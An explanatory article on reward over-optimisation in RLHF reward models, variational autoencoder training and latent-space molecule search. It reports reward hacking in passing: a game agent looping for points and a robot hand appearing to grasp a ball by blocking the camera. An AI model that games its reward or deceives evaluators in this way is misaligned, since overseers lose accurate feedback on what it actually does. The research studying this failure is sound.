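# Reward over-optimisation in generative models and in learning from human feedback

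## What it means to over-optimise a proxy objective

Over-optimisation can occur when a system maximises a proxy, a score that stands in for what people want. Raising the score improves the results at first, but beyond some point the results get worse as the score keeps rising. This occurs in models that generate images, molecules and text, including chatbots trained to score well on a model that predicts human approval.

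*Improving black-box optimization in VAE latent space using decoder uncertainty* (Notin, Hernández-Lobato and Gal, 2021) gives an example in which the goal is to generate images of the digit 3 that are as thick as possible but still look like 3s. The paper measures thickness by the sum of the pixel intensities, which works well for ordinary digits. But an unconstrained search for higher sums would ultimately produce white blobs. The images are 28 pixels square and each pixel is either black (0) or white (1), so the highest possible sum is 784, and only an entirely white image reaches it.

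The pixel sum is the proxy objective, the score that the search maximises. The true objective is what the designers want, a thick digit that a reader would still call a 3. True objectives are often hard or impossible to compute. They may depend on people's considered judgement, for example, or on a property of a molecule that someone has to measure in a laboratory. People use proxies for this reason, and there is nothing wrong with doing so.

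Let R(y) be the proxy score of an output y and T(y) its true score. Optimisation changes the outputs a system produces, and so changes the averages of R and T over those outputs. Over-optimisation is the phase in which the average of R rises while the average of T falls. It usually follows a phase in which both rise.

A single bad output with a high proxy score is not over-optimisation, because the definition concerns averages. Every proxy makes errors, and they do little harm as long as optimisation rarely produces the outputs where they occur. A proxy that overstates the gain is not enough either. If R goes up by three points and T by only one, the outputs are still improving and it would be a mistake to stop. Some papers use the term more loosely. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) say that too much optimisation "eventually hinders the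 true objective", but they also use the gap between the two scores to measure over-optimisation. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) use the term even when true performance only levels off.

### Overfitting, reward hacking and Goodhart's law

A model overfits when it does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. Overfitting therefore involves one measure and two sets of data, whereas over-optimisation involves two measures. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that an over-optimised language model really has improved at earning the proxy score. However, the score no longer tracks user satisfaction. A developer who tests the model on new prompts with the same scorer can therefore rule out overfitting and still miss over-optimisation.

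Over-optimisation is harder to distinguish from overfitting when the scorer is itself a trained network. The scorer may have overfitted its own training data, and part of the later failure would then be due to ordinary overfitting in the scorer. Gao and colleagues treat overfitting as a case of over-optimisation in which the proxy is the score on a finite sample and the goal includes performance on all other data.

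Reward hacking is the broader term, covering any system that satisfies the letter of a specification but misses its purpose. In 2016 an OpenAI agent playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners collected more points by looping through three targets than by finishing the race. Points were the wrong thing to count, whether or not the agent's racing had improved before it got worse. Gao and colleagues accordingly class over-optimisation as a special case of reward hacking. Later papers use the terms more loosely. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists "reward overoptimization" among several synonyms or near relations of reward hacking, and Aouad and colleagues treat the two as the same thing. The narrow sense is worth keeping because it implies that the true score falls as optimisation proceeds, which an experimenter can check.

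Most writers on the subject appeal to Goodhart's law, which the economist Charles Goodhart stated in a paper on British monetary policy that appeared in the volumes of a 1975 conference in Sydney. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which organised the conference and published the volumes in 1976, identifies the paper as the first reference to the law. Goodhart wrote that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ..." Strathern (1997), an anthropologist writing about university audits, put it more briefly in *‘Improving ratings’*: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Machine-learning authors often credit that sentence to Keith Hoskin, whose 1996 chapter on accountability contains a similar one.

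Goodhart's law alone gives no reason to expect over-optimisation. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as a collapse, caused by optimisation, of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. If the relationship merely disappears, raising the proxy further wastes effort but does no damage. Over-optimisation requires the relationship to turn negative, so that higher proxy scores come with lower true ones. An explanation of why that happens has to look at the particular errors in the proxy.

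### Generative models and the distance between distributions

A generative model is a probability distribution over possible outputs, such as images or sentences. *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (Kingma and Welling, 2019) describes the data as samples from an unknown process. Training adjusts the model's parameters until its distribution approximates that of the process, and the model generates an output by sampling from its distribution. A language model is a distribution over responses to a given prompt. It builds a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In reinforcement learning, where a system improves by trial and reward, researchers call the model being trained the policy.

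Seen this way, optimisation moves probability towards outputs that the proxy scores highly. It starts from some reference distribution, and one wants to know how far it has gone. The usual yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions P and Q it is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) × log( P(y) / Q(y) ),

where the sum runs over all outputs y. In words, it is the log ratio of the two probabilities, averaged over outputs from P. It is zero only when P and Q coincide.

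Suppose the reference model answers a question briefly half the time and at length the other half, and after training the policy gives long answers nine times in ten. Then KL(policy ‖ reference) is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. With the distributions swapped, KL(reference ‖ policy) is −0.294 + 0.805 = 0.511 nats. The KL divergence depends on the order of the distributions, so it is not a distance in the everyday sense.

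The asymmetry is greatest at the extremes. If short answers make up half of the reference model's outputs and a policy never produces them, the policy's KL divergence from the reference is log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the reference's divergence from the policy is infinite. Learning from human feedback uses the policy's divergence from the reference, which stays small when the policy drops half of the reference's outputs but becomes infinite when the policy gives any probability to an output the reference would never produce.

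The digit example used a variational autoencoder (VAE), a generative model that *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced. Each output of a VAE comes from a code, a short list of numbers. The decoder is a network that turns a code into a distribution over outputs. The encoder takes an image and returns a distribution over the codes that could have produced it. The codes occupy a continuous latent space, and the prior is a fixed distribution over that space that describes which codes are likely before any data is seen. In the original paper, the prior is a standard normal distribution, a bell curve centred on the origin in every direction. Generating an image means drawing a code from the prior and decoding it.

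The prior is there for a reason. An ordinary autoencoder maps each data point to a single code, and as *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) points out, nothing stops those codes from bunching into isolated clusters with large empty regions between them. A VAE's training objective, the evidence lower bound (ELBO), works against this:

ELBO = average log-probability of recovering x from its code − KL(encoder's distribution for x ‖ prior).

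The reconstruction term rewards codes that preserve the image. The KL term pulls the codes towards the prior, so that they cover the area from which the model will later draw. But training still does not expose the decoder to codes far from those of the data. Such parts of latent space are dead regions, where the decoder produces invalid or unrealistic outputs, and a search for high scores can enter them.

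### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer, but people can usually tell which of two answers they prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) builds a proxy objective from these preferences. It begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers take a language model pretrained on a large body of text and train it further on prompts paired with human-written responses. The resulting model is the starting policy and usually also the reference distribution.

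This model then writes two or more responses to each of many prompts, and labellers mark which they prefer. With these comparisons the developers train a reward model, typically a language model that they have altered to output a single number for a prompt and a response. The link between numbers and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of responses A and B to the same prompt,

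P(labeller prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible under this formula. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change any prediction, and a reward of 5 is meaningful only relative to the rewards of other responses. To compare reward models, Gao and colleagues shift each model's scores so that the starting policy's average reward is zero.

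Reinforcement learning comes last. The policy writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (often proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more probable. In the standard form that Wang and colleagues set out, the quantity to maximise is

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference).

The subtracted term is the KL penalty, and developers choose its weight β. When β is zero, training optimises only the reward model's score.

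Best-of-n sampling also optimises against a reward model, but without further training. It draws n responses to a prompt from the policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The policy stays the same, but the selected responses follow a different distribution. Gao and colleagues use the formula log n − (n − 1)/n for the KL divergence of this distribution from the original policy, which gives 0.19 nats for the better of two responses and 5.9 nats for the best of a thousand.

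### Why human comparisons are themselves a proxy

In RLHF, both the reward model and the human labels it is trained on are proxies. There is one gap between the reward model and the labels, and another between the labels and what people want.

A reward model can fail to predict which response a labeller would choose, because it has learned from a limited number of comparisons and the policy produces responses less like those in the comparisons as optimisation proceeds. More comparisons and a larger reward model both help.

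Neither helps with the gap between people's labels and what they want, which would remain even if the reward model predicted every label perfectly. Gao and colleagues recall a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as though it had grasped a ball by moving between the camera and the ball. The people comparing the clips honestly reported what they saw, so a perfect model of their choices would have rewarded the same behaviour. Lambert describes a more ordinary form of the problem that comes from labellers' working conditions. RLHF relies on the assumption that their ratings in a controlled setting mirror the desires of the people who will later use the model.

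Labellers also disagree with one another, and Wang and colleagues object that RLHF reduces varied human values to a single number. Suppose six labellers in ten prefer a formal reply to a chatty one. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the formal reply scores about 0.4 points higher, which accurately reflects a mild majority. A policy that only maximises the score will then choose the formal reply every time, even for the four in ten who preferred the chatty one.

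The second gap is much harder to study. Human judgements are expensive, so Gao and colleagues replaced the labellers with a gold reward model, a large fixed network whose scores are treated as the truth, and trained smaller reward models on its choices. Aouad and colleagues use the same design, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The true score is then easy to measure, because it is defined as the gold model's score. But this leaves out any gap between real labellers' choices and what people want, which Gao and colleagues call the main limitation of their work.

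## Bad optima in the training of a variational autoencoder

A variational autoencoder is trained to maximise the evidence lower bound (ELBO), but a useless model can have a very high ELBO. Some such models can only reproduce training examples with added noise. Others generate acceptable images from codes that contain no information about the data.

### The two terms of the ELBO

In symbols, with q(z|x) for the encoder's distribution over codes z, p(z) for the prior and p(x|z) for the decoder's distribution over outputs,

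ELBO(x) = average of log p(x|z) over codes from q(z|x) − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

Modellers would like to maximise the log-likelihood, log p(x), which measures how probable the whole model makes x. Calculating it means averaging over every possible code, which usually takes too much computation. The ELBO never exceeds the log-likelihood, and the gap between them is the KL divergence of q(z|x) from the true posterior, the distribution of codes that could have produced x under this decoder.

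The first term measures reconstruction. For continuous data the decoder usually outputs a normal distribution with mean f(z) and some variance s² in each of d dimensions (the pixels of an image, say), so that

log p(x|z) = −‖x − f(z)‖² / (2s²) − (d/2) log(2πs²).

The first part is a squared error, which a small s² magnifies. The second part grows as s² shrinks, so an accurate decoder gains by also being confident.

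If the encoder's distribution has mean μ and standard deviation σ in some latent dimension, and the prior is standard normal, the KL term's cost for that dimension is

½ (μ² + σ² − log σ² − 1) nats.

The KL penalty is zero when μ is 0 and σ is 1. It is 2.3 nats when μ is 1 and σ is 0.1, and it becomes infinite as σ goes to zero.

Averaged over the data, the KL term is the sum of the information that the codes carry about the data and the mismatch between the prior and the pooled codes of the whole data set (Demisse, 2026, *λ-VAE*, citing earlier work). Modellers want a small mismatch, but the penalty also reduces the information, which they usually want to keep.

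### Training without the KL term

If training maximises the reconstruction term alone, noise in the codes only increases the error. When the decoder multiplies a one-dimensional code by w, for example, the average squared error is (x − wμ)² + w²σ², which is smallest when σ is zero. The encoder's distribution for each image therefore shrinks towards a point. Dai, Wang and colleagues (2017) point out in *Hidden Talents of the Variational Autoencoder* that with σ at zero and the decoder's variance fixed, the model is an ordinary autoencoder with a squared-error loss. They add that keeping only the μ² part of the penalty would change little, because the encoder can make all its codes tiny while the decoder magnifies them again.

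Without the KL term, nothing ties the codes to the prior. An encoder could place two training images at −50 and 50, and the decoder could reconstruct both perfectly. But a standard normal prior almost never produces a code outside the range −4 to 4, so nearly every generated image would be nonsense. In the full ELBO, the KL penalty for a mean of 50 would be about 1,250 nats.

Even with the KL term, dead regions of the latent space remain. *Taming VAEs* (Rezende and Viola, 2018) calls them holes and shows that the ELBO does not constrain the decoder there.

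Demisse tested a model, the λ-VAE, in which the penalty is only partly disabled. The encoder's noise has standard deviation σ raised to a power λ of at least 1, while the KL term is still computed from σ. Because σ is usually below 1, the decoder receives cleaner codes without any increase in the KL term. Because of this mismatch, the modified objective is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound on the log-likelihood. A setting δ controls the strength of the effect, and as δ approaches 1 the model approaches an ordinary autoencoder. When Demisse lowered δ from 1.19 to 1.01 on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, the loss on test images improved from 0.204 to 0.189 bits per pixel and the reconstructions were sharp, but the ELBO of 256 images generated from the prior fell from −1776 to −2167.

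### A decoder that sets its own variance

So far the decoder's variance has been fixed. Many decoders instead output both a mean and a variance for each code. *Leveraging the Exact Likelihood of Deep Latent Variable Models* (Mattei and Frellsen, 2018) proves that the log-likelihood then has no upper limit, even if the decoder has only one hidden unit.

Their proof starts by choosing one training point and making it the decoder's mean for every code. The code then affects only the variance, which they set to

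variance(z) = exp(α tanh(α w·z) − α).

Here w is any fixed direction in latent space, α is a number that increases without limit, and tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. Where w·z is positive, tanh approaches 1, the exponent approaches zero and the variance approaches 1. Where w·z is negative, tanh approaches −1, the exponent approaches −2α and the variance shrinks to zero. The boundary between the two regions passes through the origin, so each region holds half of the probability under a standard normal prior.

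The likelihood of the chosen point is an average over both halves. On the shrinking half, the decoder's distribution becomes an ever taller spike centred on that point, so the average grows without limit. The spike eventually contributes nothing to the likelihoods of the other training points, but the half with variance near 1 still gives each of them a fixed positive density, so their log-likelihoods stay bounded below. The total log-likelihood therefore grows without limit.

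In a simple example, the three data points are −2, 0 and 2, and the decoder's mean is fixed at 0. Its standard deviation is 1 on half of latent space and s on the other half.

| s on the narrow half | Density at 0 | Density at −2 and at 2 | Total log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.054 | −6.76 |
| 0.1 | 2.19 | 0.027 | −6.44 |
| 0.01 | 20.1 | 0.027 | −4.22 |
| 0.001 | 199.7 | 0.027 | −1.93 |
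| 0.000001 | 199,471 | 0.027 | 4.98 |

The best single normal curve for these points has mean 0 and variance 8/3, and its log-likelihood is −5.73. The spiked model's log-likelihood exceeds this before s falls to 0.01, and every further tenfold cut in s adds 2.3. The log-likelihood can keep rising because a density, unlike a probability, can exceed 1. If each pixel is either black or white, the decoder outputs probabilities, and Mattei and Frellsen show that the log-likelihood is then always negative.

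The paper connects this result to mode collapse, in which a generative model produces only a few of the kinds of output found in its training data. Every distribution in the sequence has a single peak at the chosen training point and falls off equally in all directions, so its samples are that one training example plus noise. Any training point and any direction w will do, so training can follow infinitely many such sequences.

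An unbounded likelihood does not guarantee that a lower bound on it will diverge during training. Mattei and Frellsen tested whether it does by training a model on the Frey faces, a set of small photographs of one person's face, with no limit on the model's variance. The ELBO appeared to diverge, and the models found during training generalised worse and worse.

Their remedy is a floor under the variance. If the decoder's variance in every direction is at least ξ, then for n data points of d dimensions

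total log-likelihood ≤ −(nd/2) log(2πξ).

In practice, one adds a constant, or floor, to the decoder's output variance. With a floor of 0.01 in the example above, no model can exceed 4.15, and the spiked model stops at −6.44, below the sensible curve. A floor of 0.0001 would let the spiked model reach −4.22 and exceed the sensible curve, so having a bound does not determine how large the floor should be. On the Frey faces, mixtures of normal distributions also gave a tighter bound. Stopping the unconstrained training when its ELBO reached this bound worked better than using the floor.

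Dai and colleagues describe a different degenerate solution, in which the decoder's variance is the same everywhere but its mean is very flexible. The latent space has one dimension, the encoder is linear, and the decoder's mean is a piecewise linear function with as many segments as there are training points. The decoder can then output a training point for practically every code. Reconstruction becomes perfect as the encoder's and decoder's variances go to zero together, and the ELBO again has no upper limit.

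The KL term fails to prevent this because the pixels far outnumber the latent dimensions. For an image with 784 continuous pixels, cutting both variances tenfold improves the reconstruction term by about 903 nats per image and increases the KL term by about 1.15 nats. The resulting model generates the whole training set and nothing else. Dai and colleagues consider this threat unrealistic because the decoder's capacity would have to grow in proportion to the data set, but the spiked decoder does not require such capacity.

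### Posterior collapse

The opposite problem, posterior collapse, occurs when the variance or the weight on the KL term is too large. The encoder's distribution then matches the prior for every input, so the KL term is zero and the codes contain no information about the data.

The β-VAE, a common variant, multiplies the KL term by a weight β. If the decoder's variance s² is fixed, only the product of β and s² affects the balance between squared error and KL divergence. For example, a decoder that multiplies a one-dimensional code by w gives the model's outputs a variance of w² + s². If the data have variance 4 and β is 1, the best fit when s² is 1 has w² equal to 3, and the outputs depend on the code. When s² is 5, the noise alone has more variance than the data, so the best w is zero.

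In *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extend this reasoning to nonlinear networks. They find that the collapsed solution becomes stable when β × s² exceeds the largest eigenvalue of the data's covariance matrix, which is the variance along the direction in which the data vary most. They tested this threshold on synthetic data, on shrunken greyscale images from CIFAR-10 (a standard set of small photographs) and on Fashion-MNIST (images of clothing). With s² at 1, the predicted critical β for Fashion-MNIST was about 22.15, and the KL divergence fell to about zero at that value. Modellers can calculate the threshold before training, but it applies only to decoders with normally distributed outputs in which each pixel is independent given the code.

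More powerful decoders can collapse at β = 1. A PixelCNN, for instance, generates an image one pixel at a time and uses the earlier pixels to predict the next, so it can model images well without any code. *Fixing a Broken ELBO* (Alemi, Poole and colleagues, 2017) shows that, with sufficiently flexible networks, a model that relies heavily on its codes and one that does not use them can have the same ELBO, because each nat removed from the KL term adds exactly one nat to the reconstruction loss.

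Demisse found a near tie of this kind on CIFAR-10, where a standard VAE with a PixelCNN decoder scored 3.518 bits per dimension and a λ-VAE with the same decoder scored 3.494. Yet 378 of the standard model's 512 latent dimensions had collapsed, while none of the λ-VAE's had. Demisse also suggests why training drifts towards the empty codes. As σ approaches 1, the reconstruction term's pull on a dimension can fade faster than the KL term's, and the growing noise makes the code less useful to the decoder, which weakens the reconstruction term's pull further.

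Better optimisation may not prevent collapse, because the collapsed model can be a global maximum of the ELBO. *Characterizing and Avoiding Problematic Global Optima of Variational Autoencoders* (Yacoby, Pan and Doshi-Velez, 2020) gives a simple example in which x = θz + noise, where z is standard normal and the noise has variance 1 − θ². For every θ, x is standard normal and the encoder can match the true posterior exactly, so the best achievable ELBO is the same. Yet the code z carries 0.83 nats of information about x at θ = 0.9 and none at θ = 0, where the model has collapsed.

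They also found a case in which the ELBO favours a wrong model over the one that generated the data. The true model's posteriors had correlated dimensions, which the encoder could not represent. A model that fitted the data less well but had simpler posteriors achieved a loss of 0.196, against 0.532 for the true model.

Partial collapse is often harmless. *Unifying Latent Collapse Metrics* (Clapham, Bonheme and Grzes, 2026) compared measures of collapse across 180 trained autoencoders. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a β-VAE with 10 latent dimensions used all of them, while in one with 128, all but about 11 collapsed. The surplus dimensions were unnecessary. After correcting for scale, Clapham and colleagues could still recover properties of the image, including its class, from the encoder's means in collapsed dimensions, but those means vary so little that the noise added before decoding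 swamps the variation.

### Balancing reconstruction against the KL term

The simplest remedy for collapse is to lower β, but this weakens the constraint that keeps the codes close to the prior. In Demisse's Omniglot experiments, halving β from 1 to 0.5 raised the number of active dimensions from 17 to 21 out of 30, but the test loss rose from 0.226 to 0.242 bits per pixel and the codes moved further from the prior. The right β also depends on the data and the decoder, and its value is a poor predictor of reconstruction quality.

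Rezende and Viola let the modeller specify the reconstruction quality instead. Their method, GECO, minimises the KL divergence subject to the condition that the average squared error stays below a tolerance κ². Training minimises

KL + m × (squared error − κ²)

while it adjusts the multiplier m. When a running average of the error is above the tolerance, m grows and reconstruction counts for more. When the error is below it, m shrinks and the KL term takes over. The multiplier corresponds to 1/β, so GECO in effect finds β during training. If the decoder treats pixels independently and κ is small enough, a collapsed model cannot satisfy the condition, because it reconstructs every image as the same average.

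The constraint also stops training from reducing reconstruction error too far. Rezende and Viola observed that large models trained on the plain ELBO reduced their errors well below what a viewer could notice, but ended up with a much larger KL divergence. On CIFAR-10, the divergence between the pooled codes and the prior was 725.2 with the ELBO and 45.3 with GECO. On a coloured version of MNIST, it fell from 182.5 to 10.3. Some of that gain presumably comes from accepting larger errors, and they made the comparison on only these two data sets because it required so much computation.

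GECO still requires someone to choose the tolerance. *Efficient Iterative Amortized Inference for Learning Symmetric and Disentangled Multi-Object Representations* (2021) applies GECO to models that separate a scene into objects. It uses hand-set thresholds of −61,000 for one data set and −4,500 for another, and does not use GECO on a third.

Recent proposals change other parts of the training. *Toward Architecture-Agnostic Local Control of Posterior Collapse in VAEs* (Song, Kim and Lee, 2025) adds a loss for reconstructing the codes, which avoids the special network structures that some earlier remedies require. In *Entropic Auto-Encoding via Implicit Free-Energy Minimization* (2026), Aliahmadi attributes collapse to the explicit prior and trains on reconstruction loss alone. That would normally bring back the isolated codes of an ordinary autoencoder, so Aliahmadi uses an ensemble of encoders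 to spread the codes out, which creates a prior implicitly.

### Comparison with reward over-optimisation

The λ-VAE results on Omniglot closely fit the definition of over-optimisation, since the score on test images improved while the images generated from the prior got worse. The ELBO on the Frey faces also kept rising as the models deteriorated, but that failure was largely overfitting.

Posterior collapse resembles reward over-optimisation less closely. In Yacoby and colleagues' one-dimensional model, the ELBO, which is the proxy here, stays level as the codes lose their information. The resemblance is closer when β is large, because the collapsed model then scores higher on the weighted objective.

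The ELBO has the same general form as the RLHF objective, an average score minus a KL divergence, but in RLHF a policy can exploit errors in a learned reward model. VAE training has no learned reward model, and the log-likelihood of the spiked model really is enormous. The problem is the objective itself, which has a bad maximum or rises without limit towards a useless model.

Remedies for a faulty reward model, such as collecting more human comparisons, therefore have no counterpart here. Modellers have to change the objective or restrict the models, as the variance floor and GECO do. More training data makes the memorising decoder of Dai and colleagues harder to build, since the decoder needs a segment for every point, but does not rule out Mattei and Frellsen's construction, which works for any finite data set.

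## Searching a variational autoencoder for high-scoring outputs

Molecules are discrete, so chemists looking for a better drug have no gradient to follow from one molecule to a better one. A trained VAE has a continuous latent space, where they can follow a gradient. In latent-space optimisation, one searches this space for codes with high predicted scores and decodes the best of them. The method is prone to over-optimisation because the codes with the highest predicted scores often lie far from the training data.

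### The original method

In *Automatic Chemical Design Using a Data-Driven Continuous Representation of Molecules* (2016), Gómez-Bombarelli, Wei and colleagues applied the idea to drug-like compounds. They wrote each molecule as a SMILES string, a line of text that encodes its atoms and bonds (CCO is ethanol), and trained a VAE on 250,000 of these strings from ZINC, a database of commercially available compounds. The encoder mapped each string to 196 numbers. Alongside the VAE, they trained a network to predict chemical properties from these numbers, which grouped molecules with similar property values in the same parts of latent space.

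For the search, they fitted a Gaussian process to the codes and scores of 2,000 varied molecules. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that predicts a score at any point, with a margin of error. The score was 5 × QED − SA, where QED rates drug-likeness from 0 to 1 and SA rates how hard a molecule is to make, from 1 (easy) to 10. They started from the codes of molecules in the bottom tenth of the data, moved towards codes with higher predicted scores, and decoded the results. This consistently found better molecules than random sampling or a genetic algorithm did.

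Many of the decoded strings did not represent valid molecules. SMILES has strict rules (for example, every ring that opens must close), and the decoder had to learn them from examples. Depending on the conditions, between less than 1% and 70% of new strings were valid, and Gómez-Bombarelli and colleagues discarded the rest. They had chosen a VAE over an ordinary autoencoder to reduce the regions of latent space that decode to invalid strings, but a VAE still has some. Some of the valid molecules contained unstable or impractical chemical groups, so they recommended including as many desirable traits as possible in the score.

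### Why the search leaves the data

The decoder and the predictor both learned from the codes of real molecules, and neither is reliable far from those codes. Alperstein, Cherkasov and Rolfe (2019), in *All SMILES Variational Autoencoder*, point out that a linear predictor, w·z + b, has no maximum, because each unit of movement in the direction of w adds the same amount to the predicted score. An unconstrained search therefore never stops moving outwards. More flexible predictors may level off, but they can also have false peaks where there are no data to correct them.

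Griffiths and Hernández-Lobato (2017), in *Constrained Bayesian Optimization for Automatic Chemical Design*, tested whether distance from the data explained the invalid molecules. They took the codes of training molecules, added noise of about 1%, 10% or 50%, and decoded each code 500 times. The share of valid molecules fell as the noise grew. It was lowest for codes chosen by Bayesian optimisation, a search that repeatedly fits a model, such as a Gaussian process, to the results so far and then tests the most promising point. The distant codes also decoded to methane far too often. Methane's SMILES string is the single letter C, by far the most common character, so when a code is unlike anything in training, the most likely string may be a C followed by a stop.

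To fix this, they trained another network to estimate the probability that a code decodes properly, and multiplied the expected improvement in score by this probability. More than 80% of the codes chosen by the new search decoded to what they loosely called drug-like molecules, against less than 5% before. To count as drug-like, a molecule needed only a valid string of about five characters or more, and the number of distinct new molecules rose much less. The scores are better evidence that the constraint helped. When the objective was QED, the average score of the new molecules fell at the 79th percentile of the training data, compared with the 11th for the unconstrained search.

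### Decoder uncertainty and the thick 3s

A validity classifier needs labelled examples of good and bad codes. Notin and colleagues instead measured how uncertain the decoder was, which requires no change to the VAE's training objective. They used dropout, which switches off a random selection of a network's units, to obtain many slightly different versions of the decoder. For a code z,

uncertainty(z) = entropy of the versions' averaged prediction − average entropy of each version's prediction.

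Suppose there are two versions, one certain that z decodes to molecule A and the other certain that it decodes to B. Their average is a fifty-fifty split with an entropy of 0.69 nats, while each version alone has an entropy of zero, so the uncertainty is 0.69 nats. If both versions instead give A and B equal odds, their average has the same entropy as each version alone, and the uncertainty is zero. The measure therefore includes disagreement that comes from a lack of data but excludes randomness on which all the versions agree.

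The exact calculation would require summing over every possible output. Notin and colleagues estimated it by sampling outputs from the decoder and weighting each by the inverse of its probability. An approximation that needs less computation treats the characters of a string as independent. It worked for short arithmetic expressions but failed for molecules, where it assigned low uncertainty to most codes far from the data.

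In their simplest experiment, they searched for thick 3s, using the sum of the pixels as the proxy. They trained a VAE with a two-dimensional latent space together with a network that predicted thickness from the latent code. Starting from the codes of 300 training images, they took ten steps up the gradient of predicted thickness. In the constrained version, they rejected any step to a code whose uncertainty exceeded the 75th percentile for the training data. A separately trained classifier judged whether the results were still 3s. Codes with high uncertainty more often decoded to invalid digits, and the limit kept the search away from white blobs while still letting the digits become thicker. Bayesian optimisation gave the same result. The paper illustrates these findings with only the five best images from each method, so the findings are less precise than those of the later experiments.

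Limiting uncertainty does not necessarily lower the proxy score. When Notin and colleagues searched for arithmetic expressions close to a target formula, the limit raised the share of valid expressions from 77% to 98%. It also improved the fit of the best ten, because the search wasted fewer attempts on invalid strings.

### Penalised logP

Much of this literature uses a score called penalised logP. A compound's logP is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between its concentrations in octanol, an oily alcohol, and in water. The score subtracts penalties for molecules that are hard to make or have large rings:

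penalised logP = logP − SA − number of rings with more than six atoms.

Before combining the terms, researchers standardise each one by subtracting its average over the training molecules and dividing by its standard deviation. An average training molecule therefore scores about zero.

This score is a weak proxy for a useful drug. Griffiths and Hernández-Lobato call it mis-specified because chemists want logP to lie within a range in line with Lipinski's rule of five, a guideline for oral drugs that caps logP at 5. They used the score anyway to compare their results with earlier work.

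Notin and colleagues maximised penalised logP with a junction-tree VAE, which assembles molecules from chemical fragments and so always produces valid ones. They judged quality with filters that reject compounds that are unstable, reactive, laborious to make or "simply unpleasant to the eye of medicinal chemists". They started from 100 training molecules, took 100 large gradient steps and examined the ten highest-scoring results. They repeated this procedure ten times. One version of the search had no limit, one rejected codes with low probability under the prior, and one rejected codes with high decoder uncertainty. A molecule that failed the filters received a default score, such as the training average.

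| Limit on the search | Best score before filtering | Share of top ten passing filters | Best score after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7 | 1% | 1.2 |
| Prior probability | 3.0 | 82% | 3.0 |
| Decoder uncertainty | 8.4 | 89% | 7.7 |

The unconstrained search had by far the best proxy score but produced almost nothing useful. The limit on prior probability kept the molecules at a reasonable quality but allowed the search to move very little. Under a standard normal prior, a code's probability density depends only on its distance from the origin, so this limit confines the search to a ball around the origin, even where the decoder works well outside it.

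Notin and colleagues also tried several uncertainty limits with a smaller step size. They set these limits based on the uncertainty values found on the training data.

| Uncertainty limit | Average score of top ten | Share passing filters | Average after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95th percentile | 7.6 | 81% | 5.8 |
| 99th percentile | 10.3 | 48% | 3.9 |
| Maximum | 13.0 | 19% | 1.8 |
| None | 16.6 | 3% | 0.4 |

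Loosening the limit raised the proxy score and lowered the filtered score each time. If the filtered score stands for the true objective, this is over-optimisation as defined earlier.

The filtered score is still a poor guide to which molecules would make good drugs. Gómez-Bombarelli and colleagues report that logP in the ZINC data averages 2.46 with a standard deviation of 1.43, which allows the scores to be converted back to raw logP. Even for a molecule with the best possible SA score and no large rings, a penalised logP of 23.7 implies a raw logP above 30, meaning its concentration in octanol would be more than 10³⁰ times that in water. The filtered score of 7.7 likewise implies a raw logP above 9, nearly twice Lipinski's limit. The search limited by prior probability reached only 3.0, which is compatible with a normal logP. Notin and colleagues count that search's lower scores as a failure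 of optimisation, though a drug chemist might disagree.

In Bayesian optimisation with the junction-tree VAE, nearly all the proposed codes fell outside the limit on prior probability, so the search used the most probable code in each batch. Only 23% of the top molecules passed the filters, compared with 18% with no limit and 47% with the uncertainty limit. The team also tried subtracting a multiple of the uncertainty from the objective, which worked less well than rejecting uncertain codes outright. They suggest that a penalty discourages every move that raises both score and uncertainty, while a threshold allows such moves until uncertainty exceeds the limit.

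### Why a box around the origin is the wrong constraint

Bayesian optimisation usually needs a bounded region to search. In latent space, this is commonly a box in which every coordinate lies between −δ and δ. For a VAE that generates SMILES strings, Notin and colleagues found that increasing δ from 5 to 15 reduced the share of valid molecules from 22% to 1%. With the uncertainty limit, the share fell from 33% to 5%.

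Searching the widest box with the uncertainty limit also produced a penalised logP of 27.6, compared with 10.3 without the limit. The limit prevented many failed decodings, but it could not correct the objective, and a molecule scoring 27.6 is even less plausible as a drug than one scoring 23.7.

Restricting the search to a box assumes that the centre of latent space is safe and the outskirts are dangerous. This holds for the thick 3s, because 86% of a two-dimensional standard normal distribution lies within two units of the origin. But Moss, Ober and Diethe (2025) argue in *Return of the Latent Space COWBOYS* that the assumption is entirely wrong for the VAEs chemists typically use, whose latent spaces have many more dimensions.

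With 128 latent dimensions and a standard normal prior, nearly all the probability lies in a thin shell around the origin. The squared distance of a code from the origin is the sum of 128 squared standard normal variables, so it has mean 128 and standard deviation √(2 × 128) = 16. The distance is therefore about √128 = 11.3, with a standard deviation of about 0.7, and roughly 95% of codes drawn from the prior lie between 9.9 and 12.7 from the origin. The density is highest at the origin, but there is so little volume near it that fewer than one code in 10¹⁷ falls within half the typical distance.

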